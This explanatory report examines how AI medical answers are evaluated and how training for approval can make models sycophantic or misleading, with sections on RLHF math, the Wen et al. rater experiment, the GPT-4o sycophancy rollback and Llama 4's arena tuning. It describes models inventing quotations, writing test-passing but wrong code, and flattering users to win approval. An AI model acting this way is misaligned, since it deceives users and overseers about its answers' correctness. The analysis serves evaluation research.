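All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A developer would have to run a similar trial to find out. Medical training may not solve the problem either, since physicians in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) frequently left out an AI's valuable recommendations and scored lower than many AI systems alone.

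### Physician-written rubrics

Medical answers rarely have a single correct wording, so many researchers now score them with a rubric, a list of things a good answer to a particular question should include or avoid. OpenAI's HealthBench is a prominent example. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for misleading or inaccurate content. An AI grader marks which items apply to an answer, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total.

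A rubric gives points for completeness as well as correctness, and can also give them for communication. OpenAI reports that its models' scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for the newer o3.

HealthBench Professional, a newer test, uses questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) gives its size as 525 cases and notes that it adjusts scores for length, since long answers can satisfy more items. About a third of the cases come from physicians who were deliberately trying to make models fail. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who introduced the test, also had physicians answer every case in their own specialty, with web access and unlimited time. These are scores from May 2026, as listed in Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*:

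| | Score |
|---|---|
| MDIA v1.0.53 | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

AI answers therefore scored higher than physicians' written answers on the rubrics and in most of the preference studies. The lead is more convincing here than in the Reddit study, because these physicians had time and were trying to do well. But OpenAI made the test, and a GPT-5.4 grader scored the physicians' answers, so the grader may favour the kind of answer that OpenAI's models write. OpenAI's more recent *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as its frontier models across several health tests.

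Adding up points can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose someone writes that they have had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining the possible causes, 5 for calm and plain language, and 4 for asking about their medicines. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 15 out of 25, or 60%, while one that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 40%, even though it is clearly better.

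One remedy is to give a zero to any answer that omits the ambulance. PhysicianBench, another test in *InclusionMed*, goes further and counts a case as a success only if the assistant passes every checkpoint. That prevents good work from offsetting a serious failure, but it also gives an assistant with one trivial fault the same result as one with a fatal fault.

### Counts of harmful errors and omissions

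*First, do NOHARM* measures harm directly, using 1,100 tasks based on questions that primary care doctors send to specialists. Experts assessed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test. Following the recommendations of the 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools tested could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions from patients. The two ranges aren't comparable, because the tasks, models and definitions of harm differ.

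The high share of omissions is a particular problem for preference ratings, because patients, like readers of summaries, easily overlook what is missing. Omissions need their own score here too. In an Artificial Analysis test that compares answers with a record, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest completeness, at 64.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 98.9%.

Averages can also hide the worst omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm caused by an answer's omissions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 across nine of the benchmark's scenarios about harm reduction, which means making a risky activity safer for someone who will do it anyway. Five of the model's scores were 1.0 or lower, but one was the maximum of 4.

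### Weighting errors by severity

In this invented example, two assistants each answer 1,000 medical questions. A minor error might be giving the wrong time of day to take a vitamin, and a severe error might be telling someone with signs of a stroke to wait until morning to get help.

| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 20 | 100 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 2 |
| All errors, counted equally | 30 | 102 |
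| Total harm if a severe error counts as 50 minor ones | 520 | 200 |

C makes fewer than a third as many errors as D in total, but D makes 8 fewer severe errors and 80 more minor ones. D is therefore the better choice if a severe error does more than 10 times as much harm as a minor one, and missing a stroke surely does far more harm than that. A patient would probably prefer C, because D's minor errors are frequent enough to notice, while most patients would never see one of C's severe errors.

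Severe errors are rare, so measuring them takes many questions. If the two assistants were equally safe, a split of 12 severe errors at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With only 200 questions each, C would make about two severe errors and D probably none, which is too few to tell them apart. Even an assistant with no severe errors in 500 answers could have a true rate as high as 0.6%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If each asked one question, a severe error rate of 0.1% would affect 40,000 people a day.

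A researcher can learn more from the same number of questions by making more of them about dangerous situations, then adjusting the results for how common those situations are in everyday use. The software company needed the same adjustment for its bug rate.

Severity grades need written definitions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two versions of an AI model graded the severity of 171 omissions from clinical notes. Their agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 52 omissions that one version graded "supporting", the other graded 37 "critical". Two models from different companies reached 0.66 when they used a written rubric.

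Even with a rubric, graders can disagree about which errors are the most serious. In *One note in three* (2026), a physician regraded 20 facts and agreed with the AI's grades on 14. The AI had graded 7 facts critical, and the physician kept only 3 of them at that level. If four in seven of C's and D's severe errors were likewise really minor, D would be the better choice only if a severe error were more than 22 times as harmful as a minor one, instead of 10. Twenty facts and one physician are too few to show that AI graders are generally too strict, but it makes sense to calculate the ranking with several weights and to have physicians read every error that anyone has graded severe.

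### Who should hold the answer key

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared three possible judges of health advice. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose the better of two answers to 25 questions in their field. Members of the public and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
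|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Public with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed with the public more than with the experts. The experts' explanations suggest that this was because they objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 often overlooked, such as a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat detail as clarity, while the experts worried that too much detail could confuse or alarm a client.

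The percentages for GPT-4 are all multiples of 4, which suggests they are counts out of 25 questions. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result for only one question in each field, and the gap between the public and the experts is only a few questions. GPT-4 is also an old model. The study is still a good reason not to substitute an AI's overall preference for an expert's.

AI graders do much better when people have already decided what to look for, as with matching reports to known bugs. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other about which HealthBench items an answer met (0.707 versus 0.681, where 1 is perfect). *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a similar result, with 0.930 for its AI grader and 0.904 for individual physicians.

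Physicians also disagree when they use a rubric. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements of whether answers met particular HealthBench items and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most of the variation in verdicts (81.8%) depended on the particular case. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4%, so unusually strict or lenient physicians weren't the main cause of the disagreement.

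Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the patient's age or medicines to a question could therefore help physicians agree, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the total variation.

In *ClinConsensus* (2026), strong disagreement often concerned plausible answers that only implied an emergency threshold or a limit on a medicine. A rubric could reduce this disagreement by stating whether an answer must make such details explicit. For example, "tells the parent to call a doctor if a baby under three months has a fever" leaves less room for interpretation than "mentions when to seek help".

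Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), raters ranked doctors and AI systems consistently on whether they covered warning signs, but not on how clearly they explained things or how well they addressed the patient's concerns. Adding more physician raters might not settle the last two, because the patient has to understand the explanation.

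Evaluators should therefore divide the work among physicians, an AI grader and patients. Physicians in the relevant specialty should write the answer key before seeing either assistant's answers, and mark which errors would be severe. An AI grader can apply the key to thousands of answers, while two physicians check a sample and every possible severe error. Patients should judge whether the answers were clear and reassuring, then say what they would do next. A physician can compare that decision with the key to see whether a patient who liked an answer also understood, for example, that they needed to call an ambulance.

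## What happens when models are trained or chosen for approval

In the studies described so far, people judged answers that already existed, so their mistakes affected only the comparison. Developers also use such judgements to train models and to decide which version to release. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of error, the next model may make that error more often.

### How training changes the odds

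The penalty in RLHF limits how far training can move a model from its starting point. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and b the strength of the penalty. If training works perfectly, the new probability of y is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / b).

Answers with higher rewards gain probability at the expense of the others, and the smaller b is, the larger the shift.

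Suppose a model answers a question either confidently and wrongly or cautiously and correctly. Before training, it is wrong 25% of the time, so the odds of a wrong answer to a right one are 1 to 3. The reward model scores the confident wrong answer 0.5 higher, and b is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds by exp(0.5 / 0.5), or about 2.7. This raises them to about 0.9 to 1, which means the model is wrong 48% of the time after training.

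Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 means that raters pick the wrong answer 62% of the time. This fairly mild preference nearly doubles the error rate, and a weaker penalty would raise it further:

| Penalty b | Odds of wrong to right | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 to 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.55 to 1 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 to 1 | 48% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 49 to 1 | 98% |

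The effect also depends on the starting model. If it had given the wrong answer 1 time in 1,000, training with b at 0.5 would have raised that to less than 3 in 1,000. If the reward model had instead scored the right answer 0.5 higher, the same training would have cut the error rate from 25% to 11%. Training for approval therefore does the most harm when the starting model gives both answers fairly often and raters prefer the wrong one.

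The reward model also reproduces raters' preferences imperfectly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how reward models and AI judges respond to features such as flattery, padding and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations.

A model trained on such a reward could become wordier than anyone wants. Wen and colleagues consider this kind of failure less harmful because people can recognize the bad outputs and reject them, whereas errors that people approve are harder to catch.

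### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. It divides the possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Agreement becomes more common if the average of exp(r / b) is higher among the agreeing responses than among the correcting ones, where r is a response's reward and b is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each response is weighted by how often the starting model gives it.

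When the penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards is usually enough. When it is weak, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every correcting response earns a reward of 1, while one in ten agreeing responses earns 4 and the rest earn 0. Correction has the higher average reward, 1 to 0.4. If the model starts out agreeing 25% of the time, training with a penalty strength b of 4 lowers that to 23%, but training with b at 1 raises it to 44%. A developer who tried only the stronger penalty could wrongly conclude that this reward model was safe to use with the weaker one.

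The reward model learns from raters' choices between agreeing and correcting responses. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the average of these logarithms is positive, the reward model will give agreeing responses a higher average reward than correcting ones. This holds exactly only if the reward model has unlimited data and the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes the raters' choices.

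Lopsided choices count for more in this average, so a few pairs where raters clearly recognize the error can offset a mild preference for agreement everywhere else. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the error is obvious and they prefer the correction 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average is about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher.

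Raters may prefer agreement with a false belief because it seems kinder, or because they hold the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the request also rates the response, since that person is the most likely to hold the belief. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons and public voting sites are riskier sources of reward than independent raters, because their users usually rate answers to their own questions.

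Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models scored the endorsing responses higher on average. The researchers had told the model which side to take, so its responses may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

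Next, a model wrote several responses to each question, and the one with the highest reward was kept. As the number of responses grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on the questions where the rewards favoured agreement, and less common on the others. So the same reward model can make an assistant more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. Overall, the assistant was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

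Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from increasing. In the example with the confident wrong answer, the penalty would be 0.5, which cancels that answer's lead. They haven't tried this correction in training. It would need a program that can reliably tell agreement from neutrality, and a model in training might learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

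### An experiment with human raters

The formula can't predict how often training will lead people to approve wrong answers. Wen and colleagues measured this by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, the model answered a question about a story or article by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The models were Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

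The researchers trained with three different rewards:

- **Stories, task-specific reward:** a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question.
- **Stories, general reward:** a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- **Programs:** no reward model. A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

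The simulated reward for programs imitates how people checked them. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The simulated reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation was only 0.49 for true correctness, meaning that a program passed all the tests.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the text in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

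| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters judging stories did worse than chance.

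Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the people who judged stories and for 90% of those who judged programs, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. People made at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on stories, and they spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the trained models misled people

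Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model often switched from defending one option to defending the other, which raters noticed, while the trained model argued consistently for its wrong choice and used subtler fallacies.

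Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test a rater wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The rater approved the worse program because it passed all the rater's own tests.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of following the code. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

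The model need not have intended to mislead anyone. A program that passed two easy tests earned the full reward whether or not it worked on hard inputs, so training made such programs more common. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code under certain conditions, but here it did little better than guessing.

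### Training on correctness instead

To check whether the flawed rewards were to blame, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

On stories, this was partly due to poor writing. The reward did not encourage good explanations, so the model's arguments were unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as disapproval. On programs, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth more closely.

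People's approval of the more accurate models rose only slightly in one case and fell in another. A company that compared the versions by approval alone could have rejected the training that made its model more accurate.

### A replication with a different result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran one of the three setups, stories with the general reward, and found serious problems in the training code. The code cut off each text after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. According to GPT-4o, the remaining text was insufficient to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the text.

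The model therefore couldn't learn to answer most questions correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. But the model could earn more reward by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. Their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

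They then let both models read the full text. To fit it, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters often can't check a long source either. That is a reasonable defence of hiding the text from the reward model, though the original paper doesn't mention hiding it. It is a weaker defence of cutting the text for the model that has to answer the question, because most developers would want their model to read it.

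Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so its false approval figures still stand for those particular models. People approved more of their wrong answers after training. But the story results no longer show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, only that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when the reward gives it no way to learn the right answers.

The programming result has a milder version of the same problem. The experiment truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun it without these limits, so it is still the better evidence of the two, though the reward was simulated and only ten people judged the programs.

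No known study has repeated the human experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models are right far more often, so raters would have fewer wrong answers to approve. But the remaining errors may be harder to notice, as Saunders and colleagues found with summaries written by larger models. More time or expertise might also help raters catch errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary either.

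Some overconfidence may come from preference training itself, even when the preferred answers are correct. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The better answer in each pair was the correct one, so human approval played no part. Training made the model more accurate, but when it checked its own work, it flagged only about 45% of its errors, down from 67.8%. The remaining errors may have been harder to spot. Still, a developer who relies on a model to flag its own errors should measure that ability again after preference training, whatever the source of the preferences.

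### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside a laboratory is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

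Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the tests required for launch measured. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

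OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see from how people used it that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A small change in the balance between rewards can have a large effect. Suppose a candid reply leads an agreeable one by 0.6 on the main reward, while the agreeable reply leads by 1 on the thumbs-up reward. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and the thumbs-up reward 20%, the candid reply is ahead by 0.28 overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the agreeable reply is ahead by 0.04. If the starting model gives each reply half the time and b is 0.05, training produces a model that is candid more than 99% of the time under the first weighting and 31% of the time under the second.

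*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses such jumps mathematically. When several answers earn nearly the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can change which one earns the most, and a model that always gives the highest-reward answer will switch abruptly. Rewarding a model for keeping its answers varied makes the change gradual, but the model then gives the highest-reward answer less often. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was near such a tipping point.

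It is also unclear how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to the shift. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified it. The company did not publish error counts for the two versions, so we don't know how many more false claims the update endorsed. The case is strong evidence only that a new model can do well in a user test and still have a fault that its developer considers serious enough to withdraw the model.

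OpenAI committed to several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good.
- It would test for sycophancy before each launch.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing by experts.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general release.
- It would broaden its automated tests and user tests, and check more carefully whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour.
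- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first commitment is the most important because the company had a warning in April and overrode it. Better tests would not have helped if good user ratings could still outweigh them.

### Choosing a model by public vote

A developer can also select for approval without further training, by making several versions of a model, letting people vote on them and releasing the winner. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how approval and accuracy are correlated across the versions. If both follow a bell curve, the most popular of ten versions will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in approval. Its accuracy will be only about half a standard deviation above average if the correlation is 0.3, and about half a standard deviation below average if it is −0.3.

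Meta's Llama 4 is a clear example of a model tuned to win users' votes. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, whose operator was then called LMArena. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the version they could download, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

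In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena released, the experimental version of Maverick wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). Meta said it had tuned this version for conversation. The public version placed 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

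Two versions of one model can therefore rank about 30 places apart. The votes don't show which version made more errors, and the public version may have had other weaknesses. But someone who chose Maverick for its ranking would have received the public version, which voters liked much less. Surge AI, which sells expert rating, reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site had let some companies test many unreleased versions and publish the score of only one. They analysed two million comparisons of 243 models and identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out. Google had 10 over three months, while academic laboratories had none.

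Part of a winner's lead in such a contest is luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal strength. A company that publishes only the better score still benefits from the noise.

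Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much testing several versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues' summary of their simulation reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while their fuller description reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

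The estimates seem to measure different things. LMArena's covers luck, which new votes correct. The simulation also lets the versions differ in how much voters like them, and new votes won't remove that advantage because voters really do prefer the winner. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena said that if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That is reasonable for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot, but a hospital or a software company would also need to know whether the popular version makes more mistakes.

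Private testing on LMArena also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of LMArena data, then had an AI judge compare its answers with another model's on a test that resembles the site. With no LMArena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons. With 70% LMArena data, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the test has only 500 questions and no human votes, so the gain might not carry over to its public ranking. The experiment still suggests that a model can score much higher with a particular judge without becoming much more capable.

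Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product.

The site, now called Arena, still allows private testing. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company can test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. Arena also shares conversations from these tests to help the company improve its models. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to limit the number of versions, for example to three per company at a time, but the policy does neither.

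Arena's policy does address the two clearest problems. A score from private testing remains preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release, which should remove most of the effect of luck. A company that releases a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if it differs. That rule should prevent a repeat of the confusion over Llama 4. A company can still pick the version that voters like best, so anyone who chooses a model from the ranking should check the released version for errors on their own tasks.

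## Choosing the signal for training

Approval and correctness can diverge during training, so a developer has to decide which to reward or how to combine them. There are six main options.

| Signal | What earns a reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | The answer that raters, or a reward model, like better | It rewards errors that raters miss |
| Checked correctness alone | An answer that matches a key, or a program that passes tests | Many tasks have no such check |
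| Preference with help | The answer that raters choose after seeing a critique or looking things up | It costs more, and bad help misleads raters |
| Error detector | The version of an answer with fewer errors, according to an automatic checker | The model inherits the checker's blind spots |
| Expert rubric | An answer that covers more of an expert's list | Easy points can make up for a serious failure |
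| Threshold, then preference | The best-liked answer among those that pass a check | One bad answer that slips through the check can win |

Companies such as OpenAI combine preference ratings with error detection. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that developers disclose little about how they train for human preferences, so outsiders can't compare how they combine the two.

### Nine reward models judged by votes

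In September 2024, Frick and colleagues tested which scores of a reward model predict how well it works in training. They had measured each reward model's accuracy on human preferences, meaning how often it chose the same answer as a Chatbot Arena voter, and its accuracy on correctness, meaning how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one. They then trained with nine of the reward models:

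1. They collected 8,000 requests, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two benchmarks.
2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each request.
3. Each reward model scored the answers. Its favourite became the better answer in a training pair, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the worse one.
4. Direct preference optimization on these pairs produced nine copies of the Llama model, which differed only in the reward model that had chosen the pairs.
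5. Chatbot Arena users compared the copies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes in six days.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of the copy it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
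| None (the original model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the model they started from, by less than the margin of error. Training with these four reward models therefore brought no measurable gain, even in popularity.

Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than accuracy on correctness did. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their human preference benchmark and the votes, while the correctness scores in the table have a correlation of about 0.60. With only nine models, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.2 to 0.95 and −0.1 to 0.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

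The two InternLM2 reward models show how the measures can disagree. The 7B version scored lower on average correctness than the 20B version, yet the copy trained with it led by 31 points, so voters would choose that copy about 54% of the time. The smaller reward model was slightly better at recognizing right answers in mathematics (0.73 to 0.70) but much worse at recognizing working programs (0.44 to 0.58). Voters may have asked more of the kinds of questions it judged well.

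This experiment can't show whether preference or correctness is the better signal for training, because it ranked the nine copies by votes, and a measure of agreement with voters has an advantage in predicting votes. Nobody counted the errors in the copies' answers, so a copy that made more mistakes but wrote more attractively would have ranked higher. The experiment also compared two ways of grading a reward model and didn't train any copy on checked answers alone. A fair test would train one copy on each signal, then count the votes and errors for both.

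When Frick and colleagues applied style control to the votes, accuracy on preferences predicted the votes slightly less well, while accuracy on correctness predicted them as well as before. We should expect this if agreeing with voters partly means sharing their taste in style.

A reward model's scores in its weakest subjects also predicted the votes better than its average did. The researchers suggest that a model in training can exploit any subject that its reward model judges badly. They saw a related problem when reward models picked the best of up to 32 programs. Many of the reward models eventually made worse choices as the number of programs grew, since a larger set is more likely to contain a bad program that the reward model rates highly.

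### Reward models that follow style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can recognize a right answer when a wrong one is better presented. For one question about Schrödinger's cat, the right answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave them almost the same score, 4.48 for the right answer and 4.47 for the wrong one. It gave 4.66 to a third answer that repeated the mistake and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A model trained on these scores would learn to add the clause but would learn almost nothing about which term is correct.

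The benchmark has 1,327 questions about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model can't score well just by favoring a stronger author. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine combinations. The right answer is more elaborate in three, the styles match in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three. Guessing would score 50% in each group.

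The best reward model in 2024 scored below that when style favoured the wrong answer. A year later, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reported much better results:

| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
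| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

An experimental version of the last model, trained on more data, reached 93.5% in the hardest column, so reward models don't inevitably score style above substance.

Some of the low scores in 2024 may reflect reasonable preferences. In the general knowledge questions, the short answers averaged 40 tokens and the longest wrong answers 489, and a reader might well prefer a full answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence. This does not justify the low scores in mathematics and code, where a wrong answer is of little use. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the leading model of 2024 picked the right one only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

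Penalizing elaborate answers would not solve the problem. One model in the 2024 test scored higher when the wrong answer was more elaborate (69.4%) than when the right one was (57.5%), so it seems to have been biased towards short answers.

Using a separate correctness score didn't solve the problem either. The reward model Nemotron-4-340B scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones on the safety questions, but in mathematics and code the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. A developer who wants to reward correctness therefore needs evidence that the score tracks it, even if the score is labeled "correctness".

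### Giving raters better information

The Skywork researchers improved their reward models mainly by improving the training data. They started with 40 million pairs of answers, kept 26 million, and used people's verified choices to guide AI models that labelled the rest. In a smaller experiment, they varied what the human annotators had to work with and measured how much each set of labels improved a reward model's average score on several benchmarks:

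| What annotators had | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 3.2 points |

With the full procedure, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. In a related test, labels from AI models without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

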